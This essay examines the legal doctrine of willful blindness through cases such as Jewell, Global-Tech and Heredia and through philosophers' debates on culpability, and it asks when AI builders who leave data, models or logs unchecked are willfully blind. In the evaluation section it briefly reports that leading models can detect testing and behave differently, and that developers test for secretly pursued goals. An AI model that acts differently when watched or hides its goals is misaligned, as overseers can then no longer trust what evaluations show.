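# Willful Blindness in AI Data Collection and Oversight

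## What does willful blindness mean, and what is there to inspect in an AI system?

Willful blindness is a legal doctrine under which a court may treat someone as having known a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. The usual example is a drug courier, the "classic" willfully blind actor in Deborah Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009). A stranger offers a man far more than the going rate to carry a sealed case across a border. The man suspects drugs. He could open the case or ask what is in it, but he deliberately does neither, so that if customs officers stop him he can truthfully say he did not know what was inside.

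Many crimes require knowledge, so his answer might be a defense if there were no willful blindness doctrine. Sarch (2019) points out in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* that if ignorance were always an excuse, people would have a clear incentive to stay ignorant while committing crimes.

Critics now also describe companies that build AI as willfully blind. These companies train models on billions of documents that no person has read, and the models consist of billions of numbers that no person can interpret by eye. Not having looked is therefore normal in the field and proves little on its own. Whether a company was willfully blind depends on what the builders suspected and what they could have checked.

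### The ladder of mental states

Criminal law grades wrongdoing by state of mind. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a model for US legislatures, has four grades, and Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks them from most to least culpable. A person acts purposely when the wrong is their conscious aim. They act knowingly when they are aware of the relevant fact or, if the crime concerns a result, practically certain that the result will follow. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when they should have noticed such a risk but did not.

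Suppose a company trains an image generator on pictures from the web, and some of the pictures are illegal. If its engineers looked at those pictures and recognized what they were, they had actual knowledge. If they understood that scraped collections carry a serious risk of containing such pictures and went ahead without a good reason, they were reckless. If they never considered the risk, but any careful engineer would have, they were negligent.

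Willful blindness is a mental state between knowledge and recklessness. Under the test the US Supreme Court stated in *Global-Tech* (2011), reproduced by the Vermont Legislature, a person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. *Global-Tech* was a civil patent case, the first in which the Court applied this criminal-law doctrine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011). In the Court's view, a willfully blind person comes very close to having known the fact, whereas a reckless person merely knows of a risk. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a model jury instruction for the western United States, jurors may not find that a defendant knew a fact if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish", or actually believed otherwise, for example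 that there were no drugs in the car.

The level of suspicion required is less settled. Sarch thinks that a courier who puts the chance of drugs at 30 or 40 percent, and then avoids finding out, is already willfully ignorant, but the Supreme Court's wording suggests a higher threshold. Sarch's converse case matters more for AI. Someone who puts the chance at 60 percent, has no feasible way to check, and makes no effort to stay ignorant may well be reckless to go ahead, but is not willfully blind, because there was no feasible check to avoid. Whether a builder of AI systems is willfully blind therefore depends partly on what the builder can inspect and how much effort and money that takes.

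### From the web to a working model

A pipeline is the chain of automated steps that collects data, filters it and trains a model on it. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers usually acquire the data, clean it, remove duplicates and then select for safety. Few developers publish the details of these steps. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published them for its Olmo 3 language models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports counts for each step, and the data was also released, so outsiders can check the paper's account.

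Crawlers collect web text by following links and saving the pages they find. Many AI builders skip this work and start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Olmo 3 started from 104 of its snapshots, which held 252.6 billion documents. A person would need about 8,000 years to read them at one per second, but searching text on this scale is feasible. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a compressed index of 46 terabytes of web text, similar to a book's index but covering every string of characters. This took 50 days on a single machine with 128 virtual processors. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days, or 19 hours on 1,500 machines. Counting how often a short phrase occurs in the collections they indexed takes less than a second, and they put a public search page online. The tool finds only exact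 strings of text, so it cannot find images or passages that nobody thought to search for.

Builders next filter the data, so they are already inspecting it by machine. The Olmo team used a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then rules about length, symbols, repetition and language, and cut the pool to 38.8 billion documents. Such rules are crude, and a classifier is more precise. A classifier is a small model that learns from labelled examples and scores each new document, and the builder discards those that score above a chosen threshold. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) combined the two methods to find text related to biological weapons. A keyword list cleared about 92 percent of the documents without further review, using almost no computation, and a classifier could then check the ones that contained two or more suspect terms.

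The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, and the classifier used an estimated 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. At two dollars per processor-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assume, the run cost less than $6,000. That covers one topic and a fairly small model. A builder worried about ten topics would need more lists and more labelled examples, and larger datasets cost more to scan. Still, given this figure, it is hard to argue that a company that can afford to train on large amounts of text can't afford to inspect it.

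This kind of inspection can also be missed because each builder assumes that another has done it. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) drew on three well-known datasets that all derive from Common Crawl, and trained no quality classifier of its own. Relying on other people's filtering is not unusual, but anyone who reuses a filtered dataset also inherits the gaps in its filter. Builders do search entire collections when they want to know what is in them. *MobileLLM-R2* searched its data thoroughly for benchmark questions and removed 2.3 million documents that shared a run of thirteen words with one, because a model that has seen the test questions gets inflated scores.

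Removing duplicates depends on hashing. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Identical files always have the same fingerprint, and different files almost never do, so a computer can find copies by comparing fingerprints without anyone opening the files. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes this as a "fast, low-cost pass". *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) reports 933 processor-hours and 1.5 terabytes of memory for 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments). This step alone cut Olmo 3's pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion.

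Hash matching makes the same comparison against a different list. Child-protection organisations keep fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and comparing a dataset against them can identify illegal images without anyone viewing them. Outside researchers used the method on LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to images. A builder who already computes hashes to remove duplicates has most of what the method requires, but also needs access to the list and the image files. The fingerprints must also survive resizing and compression, which ordinary hashes do not, since they change completely when a single pixel changes. The method cannot detect images that nobody has catalogued.

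Training is the expensive step. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training Olmo 3's largest model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors and cost about $2.75 million. During training, the log and the checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) can be inspected, but usually only the developer has them. Even for the developer, thorough testing may take too much computing. The Olmo team's preferred way of measuring progress did for the 32-billion-parameter model, so they averaged four neighbouring checkpoints and tested the result, which gave them a usable estimate with much less computing.

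Once a model exists, people can run evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do or tends to do. Some are simple. The one that O'Brien and colleagues used consists of multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology, and anyone with access to a model can run it cheaply. Others require specialists and weeks of work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers now test whether models secretly pursue goals that conflict with the developers' intentions, and outside evaluators run experiments of their own. An evaluation covers only what its designer chose to test. Olmo 3's suite for its base models has 43 tasks on skills such as arithmetic and coding, and a good score on them is no evidence either way about a model's weapons-related capabilities. The same safety report also documents that leading models can sometimes detect that they are being tested,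 and may then behave differently.

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings instead of relying on its outputs. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. Researchers record these numbers, look for patterns that go with a particular concept or with a falsehood, and then change a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes too. They need the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so anyone other than the developer can do this work only on models whose weights are public. It has no standard price, because much of it is still research. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) cautiously suggests that these methods might be harder for a model to mislead than a standard benchmark, but also notes that Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, has doubts about detecting deception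 this way.

How a developer releases a model determines who can inspect it afterward. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can test the model, but as O'Brien and colleagues stress, nobody can recall the copies. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, outsiders see only what the service returns. The training data usually stays private in both cases. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, but hash matching requires the data itself. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the AI company xAI to block even these summaries.

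The last opportunity is monitoring, which means reviewing what a model does and any reasoning it writes down while people are using it. The company that runs the service holds the logs. Its staff can read a sample, or a second model can read everything and flag what looks wrong, at a cost that rises with use. When someone else runs an open-weight model, there may be no log, or the only log may be on that person's computer.

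### Four reasons for not having looked

A builder who did not look may have had any of four reasons, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which.

If a small team takes over a popular dataset and nobody considers that it might contain medical records, the team is not willfully blind, because the first half of the test requires suspicion. The team may still have been negligent, and in some settings the law may treat it as having constructive knowledge, meaning knowledge of what it ought to have found out. The person in Sarch's discussion who meant to investigate and then forgot or got distracted is not willfully blind either.

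The builder may also have been unable to look. There may have been no tool, as with many questions about what goes on inside a model, or the tool existed but the builder had no access to the fingerprints, the weights or the logs. Sarch's definition covers only a failure to take "reasonably available steps", so it excludes these cases. But the excuse no longer applies once a check becomes practical. Searching a petabyte of text, for example, was impractical for most people until recently.

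Cost is a harder reason to judge. Every team leaves some checks undone, and skipping one can be correct if a limited budget goes to a more serious risk, but reckless if the neglected risk was substantial and the saving trivial. Cost can also be a pretext. Sarch gives the example of a car company head who suspects that middle managers are falsifying emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to put the money into the new headquarters, never to raise the matter again, and to stay away from any engineer who might know. Cost might explain the first instruction, but the other two save no money.

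The fourth reason is that the person preferred not to know. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises reviews by psychologists and economists, according to which people put off getting information that threatens their beliefs, makes them feel bad or creates obligations. Obligations probably matter most to a company, since a finding may require it to delete a dataset, delay a product or report to the authorities. Only this fourth reason amounts to willful blindness, and only when the person also has a strong suspicion. According to Sarch, most courts look for an aim to remain ignorant. Sarch favours a somewhat wider reading, under which it is enough to know that one's choice will preserve one's ignorance, and some decisions about cost would then count as well.

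Nobody can directly observe a company's preference for not knowing, but the cost of a check it skipped can be evidence of one. Perrier's *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) bases its formal account of wilful blindness in companies on this point. The evidence is strong when a firm deliberately chose not to run a cheap test that would very likely have settled the matter. It is weaker when the firm didn't run the test but may not have thought of it.

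A legal finding of willful blindness requires a court, and proof of what particular people believed and what they did to avoid learning more. People often use the term without such proof, as a moral or political charge. Sarch quotes the American judge Jed Rakoff, who asked whether senior bankers before the 2008 crash had failed to inquire into mortgage fraud because they did not want to know the answer. Rakoff raised the question in a magazine article, not a ruling. Politicians have used similar language about AI companies. In July 2025, a US Senate subcommittee on crime held a hearing on the companies' use of copyrighted works under the title *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2025), which put a suspicion on record but was not a legal finding.

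## How do courts tell deliberate ignorance from carelessness?

Jurors have to infer from conduct what a defendant suspected and whether the defendant meant to avoid finding out. American judges have argued for fifty years about what conduct is enough to prove this. Most of their cases involve drugs or stolen goods, but the Supreme Court stated the test in a patent case about a deep fryer.

### The copied fryer

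The French company SEB invented a home fryer that stayed cool on the outside and patented it in the US in 1991. According to the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers in 1997. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could legally sell its design, but did not tell him that the design was a copy. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha started selling the fryer that same month.

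SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe the patent, since Sunbeam and two other companies were reselling the fryers in America. Pentalpha answered that it had not known of the patent until April 1998, when Sunbeam told it about an earlier lawsuit. No direct evidence contradicted this. The appeals court ruled against Pentalpha anyway, because the company had "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that SEB had a patent, and the court regarded that as a form of actual knowledge.

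The Supreme Court held that inducement requires knowledge and that the appeals court's test, indifference to a known risk, was too weak. The test required neither belief in a high probability nor deliberate avoidance, since a known risk can be small and a person can be indifferent to it without doing anything to stay ignorant.

Pentalpha lost even under the stricter test. It had researched the market and copied the fryer's technology, so a jury could conclude that it thought the technology was advanced and valuable, and therefore probably patented. Its chief executive, John Sham, was named as an inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack US markings. The justices put most weight on his decision not to tell the lawyer about the copying. They saw no motive for this except to prepare a claim of plausible deniability. When Sham was asked whether the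 lawyer would have done better had he known of SEB's design, he replied only that patent searches are not easy, which was why he hired lawyers.

So Pentalpha arranged an inquiry but withheld the fact most likely to make it succeed. An AI company would be doing much the same if it hired an outside auditor to look for pirated books in its training data but concealed which websites the data came from. A company that never hired an auditor is a harder case.

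Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, argued that willful blindness is not knowledge, since a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He thought legislatures should decide whether the two are equally blameworthy, because that is a moral question. He also thought the doctrine was unnecessary, because facts that point to willful blindness often point to actual knowledge too. This argument applies readily to companies. An email ordering staff not to scan a dataset may be good evidence that its sender already knew what a scan would find. Finally, Kennedy objected that the Court appeared to have endorsed the doctrine for all federal crimes that require knowledge, even though this was a patent case and the Court had not heard from criminal defense lawyers.

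It is doubtful that the appeals courts all agreed on the majority's two requirements, although the majority wrote that they appeared to. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, commented that few if any courts had previously required separate proof of deliberate actions. The Court's own footnote quotes an Eighth Circuit ruling under which it is enough that a person with strong warning signs "intentionally failed to investigate". In *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, Simons (2022) also criticizes the Court for glossing over significant differences between judges. These differences go back to the case that made the doctrine prominent in American drug prosecutions.

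### The car from Tijuana

*United States v. Jewell* (Browning, 1976) is a majority opinion from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered Jewell and a friend $100 to drive a car across the border. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right", but Jewell accepted. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed an empty space but did not investigate it. The space was a secret compartment holding 110 pounds of marijuana. A federal agent testified that Jewell thought there was probably something illegal in the car but, having found nothing himself, assumed that the border officers wouldn't either.

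The trial judge told the jury that it could convict even if Jewell was not aware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance was entirely the result of "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". Browning upheld the conviction. He considered deliberate ignorance as culpable as knowledge, though philosophers dispute this. He also pointed out that people ordinarily say they "know" things without being absolutely certain of them, and he feared that drug smugglers would exploit deliberate ignorance if it were a defense.

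Browning based his definition on section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*. Under that section, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. The section does not mention avoidance, so a company that was almost certain its dataset contained illegal images would know it under the Code, even if it had no tool for checking. But the Code may be too lenient toward someone who avoids finding out more before they are aware of a high probability. Rollin Perkins, a criminal law scholar whom Kennedy cited in *Jewell*, complained that it does not cover a buyer who has been warned that goods may be stolen and takes care to form no belief either way.

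The drafters also limited the rule to existing facts. In a comment that Browning reproduced, they explained that it does not apply to the future results of a person's conduct. A dataset's contents and a finished model's ability to give working instructions for a weapon are existing facts, but whether a user will later hurt people with those instructions is a future result. Simons reports that courts have not applied willful blindness to results, although he thinks that in theory they could. The doctrine therefore fits a developer who did not inspect its data or test its model better than one who did not try to predict the harm.

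Kennedy, then an appeals judge, dissented in *Jewell* too, with three colleagues. He preferred the Code's wording to the trial judge's because the judge had not told jurors that Jewell must have been aware of a high probability. Kennedy gave the example of a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a wrapped present. Even if the child is determined to get it home without learning what is inside, he is innocent because he has no reason to suspect drugs. *Global-Tech* later combined the Code's high-probability requirement with the avoidance requirement from cases like *Jewell*. It left three points unsettled, and the outcome for a company that never runs a scan depends on all of them.

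### Is it enough not to ask?

Nicholas Janis, a gambler in the Chicago area, co-owned a house and rented it out through an acquaintance in an illegal betting ring, which took bets there by telephone. Prosecutors pointed out that the house was just off Janis's daily route to work and that he could easily have driven past to see what was going on. Posner (1990), in *United States v. Giovanetti*, replied that this was a lack of curiosity, not avoidance. It would have been avoidance if the house had been on Janis's normal route and he had taken a detour for fear of what he might see. Posner held that the trial judge should not have instructed the jury on deliberate ignorance, and Janis got a new trial.

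Posner, a judge on the Seventh Circuit, also allowed for purely mental avoidance, in which a person cuts off their normal curiosity "by an effort of will". This exception could leave little of the rule, since almost anyone who fails to ask could be accused of suppressing the urge. He retreated from it 25 years later in *United States v. Roberto Macias* (Posner, 2015), the case of a man who had moved money to Mexico for a drug cartel. Macias had once smuggled migrants, and he testified that he thought the money came from that business. He had never asked. Citing *Global-Tech*, Posner reversed the drug conspiracy conviction, which carried a 25-year sentence. The result might have been different if a cartel member had offered to explain what they smuggled and Macias had replied that he didn't want to know.

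Posner did allow one exception. Failing to ask questions can suggest deliberate ignorance when it is unnatural, because the person's duties require them to know the answer. Macias only moved money and did not need to know how the cartel had earned it. A company's head of data safety is in a different position, because their job is to find out what the data contains.

Other rulings are harder on people who don't ask. In a short decision that does not bind later courts, the Ninth Circuit (2016) considered the case of a man who accepted a ride after strangers offered him $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat. During the hours-long van ride, which ended at a deserted beach at midnight, others in the van talked about unloading marijuana. The judges held that a jury could treat his failure to inquire "under these circumstances" as deliberate ignorance. The evidence that he was suspicious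 was so strong that they did not look for a separate step he took to avoid learning the truth.

A person's failure to check something can also be evidence of deliberate ignorance if that person checks carefully elsewhere. According to Justia's summary of *United States v. Chogsom* (2019), a defendant named Tantchev did not give certain shipping containers the scrutiny he applied in another part of his business. The Seventh Circuit held that jurors could draw a negative inference from the difference. A prosecutor could make a similar argument about a developer that searches every document for leaked test questions but never for illegal images. The inference would be weaker if the two searches needed different tools, or if the developer had never thought of searching for illegal images.

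Leaving a report unread can also raise the question of deliberate ignorance. Two senior accountants at the Stanford financial group, whose owner ran a multibillion-dollar fraud, testified that they had received the bank's reports to its regulator but had not looked at them for the relevant information. Verrilli, Caldwell and Stamper explain in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that prosecutors requested a deliberate ignorance instruction because of this testimony, and the trial judge gave it. The case does not settle that question, because the appeals court found so much evidence of actual knowledge that any error in giving the instruction would have been harmless. It therefore offers little reassurance to an AI company that collects safety logs and never opens them.

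Canadian and English judges more readily treat a failure to inquire as willful blindness. In *Sansregret v. The Queen* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada described a willfully blind person as someone who sees the need for an inquiry but declines to make it because they do not wish to know the truth. In the shipping insurance case *The Star Sea* (2001), the House of Lords held that "blind-eye knowledge", as English lawyers call it, requires a suspicion about specific facts and a deliberate decision not to confirm them. Neither test requires active steps to avoid the truth, but both require an actual decision not to inquire, which a ship owner or software company that was merely careless has not made.

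In an American court, the best defense for a company that never ran a scan is often that it took no action: there was no meeting or instruction, and nobody switched anything off. That defense fails if the company cancelled a planned scan or told an engineer to stop looking. It is also weaker than it sounds after *Global-Tech*, because Sham's failure to tell the lawyer was itself an omission. His silence counted because he chose it and because it made the lawyer's inquiry less likely to find the patent.

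### Does the reason for not looking matter?

Carmen Heredia was driving her mother, an aunt and her two children from Nogales to Tucson in a borrowed car when border agents stopped her. They smelled perfume and found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, packed among dryer sheets. Heredia admitted she had suspected drugs, because her mother was nervous and was carrying a lot of cash despite having no job. But she said she became suspicious only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over. She wanted the jury to be told that ignorance counts as deliberate only if the person avoided the truth in order to have a defense if prosecuted.

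Kozinski (2007), writing for the Ninth Circuit majority in *United States v. Heredia*, held that prosecutors need not prove why a defendant avoided the truth. In his view, the doctrine asks whether a person has enough information to count as knowing, regardless of why they didn't take the last step. He thought the word "deliberately" protected people like Heredia well enough, since someone who fails to investigate because of coercion, an emergency or "lack of meaningful choice" has not made a deliberate choice. The jury had evidently not believed her account, and her conviction stood. The Ninth Circuit still follows this rule, as the commentary on its current model instruction confirms.

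Judge Andrew Kleinfeld agreed with the result but not the rule. He wanted jurors to have to find that the defendant avoided the truth in order to deny it later. Without that element, he argued, the law would require people to investigate others, a duty Congress never enacted. A son who suspects that his mother, "a child of the sixties", has marijuana in her suitcase would have to search her clothes before driving her to Thanksgiving. FedEx could also be liable, because it knows that some of its packages must contain drugs and chooses not to open them, even though it does so to save time and money and to avoid offending customers.

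Kozinski himself counted three other federal appeals courts that had adopted the motive requirement Kleinfeld supported. Four years later, the Supreme Court left motive out of its two-part test, though it relied heavily on Sham's apparent motive as evidence. Simons goes further and describes the doctrine as recklessness plus a culpable motive. On that view, a person who was too afraid to investigate a violent drug dealer may be reckless but is not willfully blind.

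A company that skips a scan will usually say it did so to save money or time. If Kleinfeld is right, this is a complete defense when jurors believe it, and prosecutors need a document or a witness to show that the company wanted deniability. If Kozinski is right, saving money is no defense once the company believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately declined to check, unless the cost left it no meaningful choice. Kleinfeld complained that nobody knew what "meaningful" meant. A volunteer group that can't afford to process a billion images might qualify for this exception, but a company that spends millions on training and skips a check costing a few thousand dollars probably would not.

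Kozinski's rule makes deliberate ignorance much easier to prove, since companies rarely write down that they wish to stay ignorant. It also covers more people who did not intend to cheat anyone, so its reach depends heavily on how strong a suspicion the law requires.

### How probable is "high"?

None of these opinions defines "high probability" as a number. Some judges, including the one who instructed the jury in the *Macias* trial, speak of a "strong suspicion" instead, and it isn't clear whether the two are the same. Simons's example of someone who is only reckless is a courier who sees a 20 percent chance of drugs, which leaves a wide gap between that figure and a high probability.

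For anyone who handles files in bulk, it matters even more whether the high probability applies to a particular file or to the collection as a whole. Kozinski answered the FedEx example in a footnote. If a tiny percentage of the packages contain drugs, there is no high probability that any particular package does, so FedEx is not willfully blind. But if one package leaks white powder and the carrier fails to investigate, it may be liable.

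Suppose a company downloads a billion images from the web, and one image in ten million is illegal. The chance that any given image is illegal is 0.00001 percent, which is far from high, but the company should expect about 100 illegal images in the collection. If the risks are independent, the chance that there are none is (1 − 1/10,000,000) raised to the power of a billion, or roughly e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The company can therefore be almost certain that it holds illegal images without particularly suspecting any one of them.

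Kozinski's footnote helps the company if the law requires knowledge about a specific file, but much less if knowing that the collection contains some illegal files is enough. FedEx also carries each package briefly for a different customer, while a developer copies the whole collection for its own use and keeps it. Neither Kozinski nor Kleinfeld had any reason to consider that situation. Under either reading of the law, the company's position changes once an outside researcher or a user reports specific files, because the report gives it reason to suspect those files, just as the white powder would give FedEx reason to suspect a particular package.

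The company may also have actually believed that the data was clean. Under both the Code and the Ninth Circuit's instruction, that belief rules out knowledge, even if it was foolish. A developer that sincerely trusted a supplier's filter can rely on this rule, but jurors may find it hard to accept that the trust was sincere if the developer's own staff had doubted the filter in writing.

### Can jurors keep the line?

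Jurors have to apply these distinctions, and they may use the willful blindness doctrine to convict people who were only negligent. Posner called this the most powerful criticism of the doctrine. Jurors who are told that ignorance can count as knowledge may see that a defendant could easily have checked and conclude that the defendant should have. The risk seems especially great when checking would have been easy and the discovery was shocking, such as abuse images in a company's training data.

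Kozinski was not worried that jurors would convict Heredia for carelessness. They had to find both elements beyond a reasonable doubt, and the judge had told them not to convict her if she was "simply careless". Courts presume that jurors follow instructions, and he saw no reason to think they would do worse here, though the legal presumption doesn't establish how jurors actually behave. Four of his colleagues dissented, in an opinion by Judge Susan Graber. She thought that the instruction lowered the required mental state toward recklessness or negligence, and that prosecutors did not need it. If a husband comes home at one in the morning every week with lipstick on his shirt, she wrote, his wife's friends will agree that she "knows", even if she refuses to seek confirmation.

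Posner had a better reply, which was to keep the instruction from the jury unless there is evidence that the defendant actually avoided finding out. The ostrich in the popular story buries its head so as not to see, which is more than carelessness. If a prosecutor can show only that the defendant failed to look, the judge should ask the jurors only whether the defendant knew. This protects defendants without relying on jurors to grasp a fine distinction, but only if trial judges are strict about it and appeals courts correct them when they are not.

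Appeals courts often don't need to distinguish deliberate ignorance from carelessness. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Fofanah* (2014), a man convicted of shipping stolen luxury cars to Guinea argued that the trial judge had no basis for instructing the jury on conscious avoidance. The court did not decide whether he was right, because overwhelming evidence that he knew the cars were stolen made any error harmless. Such rulings are sensible in individual cases, but they leave few clear examples of where carelessness ends and deliberate ignorance begins.

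Simons supports the doctrine in principle but concludes that courts should narrow it sharply or, better, stop using it until research shows that people can apply it accurately and consistently. He wants studies of how ordinary people and lawyers understand terms such as "knowledge", "recklessness" and "deliberate avoidance".

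## Is choosing not to know as bad as knowing?

Courts convict willfully blind people of crimes that require knowledge, usually on the moral ground that choosing not to know is as bad as knowing. Husak and Callender named this claim in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994). They complained that judges and scholars often assert it but seldom defend it.

The argument for the equal culpability thesis starts with a person who suspects that what they are about to do has some feature that would make it wrong, such as drugs in the case they are carrying. They could easily find out, but they decline because they want to stay ignorant, and then they go ahead anyway. The conclusion is that they are as blameworthy as someone who did the same thing knowing about the drugs.

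Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises show that the person did something wrong but not how wrong it was. Husak and Callender found only one explicit attempt to fill this gap. The criminal law scholars Rollin Perkins and Ronald Boyce wrote that no honest person would deliberately avoid the truth for fear of learning that their plan was illegal. Husak and Callender agree, but point out that not all dishonest people are equally culpable.

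Justice Kennedy objected in *Global-Tech* that willful blindness is not knowledge, and Husak and Callender give an example where this is clearly true. Two people each find a gem and believe, correctly and on the same evidence, that it is a diamond. One has no way to test it. The other has a ruby and knows that a diamond would scratch it, but doesn't try because he prefers not to know. If the first person doesn't know that his gem is a diamond, neither does the second, because the second person's reason for skipping the test gives him no more evidence that it is one. The thesis that choosing not to know is as bad as knowing therefore has to be about blame.

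It also matters whose culpability is compared with the willfully blind person's. Sarch rejects the idea that the willfully blind person need only be as culpable as the least culpable person who could be guilty of the same crime. A secretary whose domineering boss bullies her into helping with a fraud may know about it and still deserve little blame. A slightly lazy accountant might deserve as much blame, but that would be an absurd reason to treat the accountant as having known. Sarch instead compares two people who are identical except that one knows the fact and the other is willfully ignorant of it.

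This comparison weakens one of Husak and Callender's doubts. They suspect that many willfully ignorant people are less culpable than knowing ones because they are usually couriers, who play a small part in someone else's scheme. But a courier who knows also plays a small part, so the size of the role doesn't make the willfully ignorant courier less culpable than the knowing one. Willfully ignorant people also aren't always minor figures, as Sarch's example of the head of a car company shows.

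### Suspicion, an easy check and a motive

Husak and Callender think that a person can be willfully ignorant of something even if they should think it is unlikely. They imagine a foreigner who offers two American tourists $100 each to carry a suitcase home and won't say what is in it. The tourists are nervous, so he gives each of them a suitcase and promises that one of the two is empty. Each tourist now has at most an even chance of carrying drugs. With three tourists and two empty suitcases, each should think that their own suitcase probably contains nothing illegal. In Husak and Callender's view, even these tourists can be willfully ignorant, because they have good reason to be suspicious.

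That seems right as a description of the tourists, but it makes the equal culpability thesis harder to defend. Husak and Callender say that culpability falls as suspicion weakens. A tourist who accepts a one-in-three chance of smuggling drugs has accepted much less than a courier who is certain of it, so anyone defending the thesis needs another reason to consider them equally culpable.

Choosing not to know might be as bad as knowing when the truth is easy to check. Husak and Callender require that the person passed up "reliable, quick, and ordinary measures" for learning the truth. Someone with a locked suitcase and no key may have no such measure left, but they could have asked the owner what was inside when he handed it over. The harder it is to check, the less a person's failure to do so reveals about their attitude to the harm.

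Husak and Callender also require the motive that Judge Kleinfeld wanted jurors to find in *Heredia*, a wish to preserve a defense. Criminal defense lawyers are a difficult case for this view. Luban (1999) writes in *Contrived Ignorance* that they rarely ask a client "Did you do it?" Instead, they ask what evidence the police have, and they cut off a client who seems too eager to confess. They do this to preserve deniability, yet many people think they are doing their job properly.

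*Willfully Blind for Good Reason* uses two such cases against the motive requirement: a defense lawyer who suspects a client of committing perjury, and a pain doctor who suspects a patient of lying about being in pain. Hellman argues that both are justified in not finding out. On her view, contrived ignorance is culpable when the decision to remain ignorant is unjustified. This explains why the lawyer differs from the drug courier, although the explanation depends largely on a further theory of which reasons justify ignorance. Her view also covers a courier who never thinks about the police and just can't be bothered to look, whom the motive requirement would exclude.

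### The fox and the ostrich

Luban distinguishes two characters who might both satisfy the premises. The fox has already decided to do wrong and arranges to stay ignorant so that he can deny responsibility later. The ostrich has no such plan but can't bear to face the truth, perhaps because she would then have to choose between her conscience and something she wants.

The fox is at least as bad as someone who knows, and may be worse, because he has also tried to prevent anyone from holding him responsible. His wish for deniability suggests that he would have gone ahead even if he had known the truth. A courier who would hand the suitcase back on finding drugs gains little from deniability, because he would have done nothing that he needed to deny.

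Luban thinks the answer for the ostrich depends on what she would have done if she had known. If she would have gone ahead anyway, her ignorance made no difference to her conduct, and it is hard to see why it should reduce her blame. If she would have stopped, the wrong mattered to her, and she seems closer to someone who is merely reckless.

One difficulty is that perhaps nobody, including the ostrich herself, knows what she would have done had she known the truth. In Jewell's case, Agule notes in *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant* that the stranger in the Tijuana bar first offered to sell Jewell and his friend marijuana, and they declined. Their refusal might suggest Jewell would also have refused to carry it, but people who don't want to buy a drug may still be willing to transport it for money.

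Another objection is that it is wrong in principle to blame people for what they would have done. Agule describes Sarch's example of a vandal so malevolent that he would have committed terrorism given the chance. The law punishes him only for vandalism, and Agule thinks people ordinarily blame one another in the same way. Luban can reply that the ostrich, unlike the vandal, actually did the wrong she is blamed for. Asking whether knowledge would have stopped her is a way of finding out how little she cared about that wrong when she acted.

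Someone who avoids learning the truth about what she is doing is still blameworthy, even if she would have stopped had she known. *You Oughta Know* argues that, barring exceptional cases, it is immoral in itself to avoid knowledge because it would be enough to make you act morally. A person who does this suspects that the truth would change her mind, so she avoids finding out. That makes her worse than someone who would have stopped but had no way to find out, though not necessarily as bad as someone who knew and carried on.

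### What refusing a free check reveals

The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe (2018) defends a much broader version of the thesis. Yaffe starts from the idea that knowledge matters to blame because acting with it shows how little weight a person gives to other people's interests. Using a simple formal model, Yaffe argues that a person who fails to inquire shows exactly the same disregard for others as one who acts knowingly.

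A simplified example with invented figures shows how this kind of argument can work. A driver is offered $1,000 to take a car across a border, and any drugs in it will do $10,000 worth of harm. If he knows the car contains drugs and goes anyway, he must count other people's losses at less than a tenth of his own. If he thinks there is a 50 percent chance of drugs and can't check, the expected harm is $5,000, so going shows only that he counts their losses at less than a fifth of his own.

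Now suppose this second driver could check the car reliably and for free. If he counted other people's losses at more than a tenth, he would turn the job down on finding drugs. He would then have no reason to refuse the check, because it would let him take the $1,000 when the car was clean and avoid the harm when it wasn't. If he does refuse, he must count their losses at a tenth or less, so his ignorance doesn't hide his priorities.

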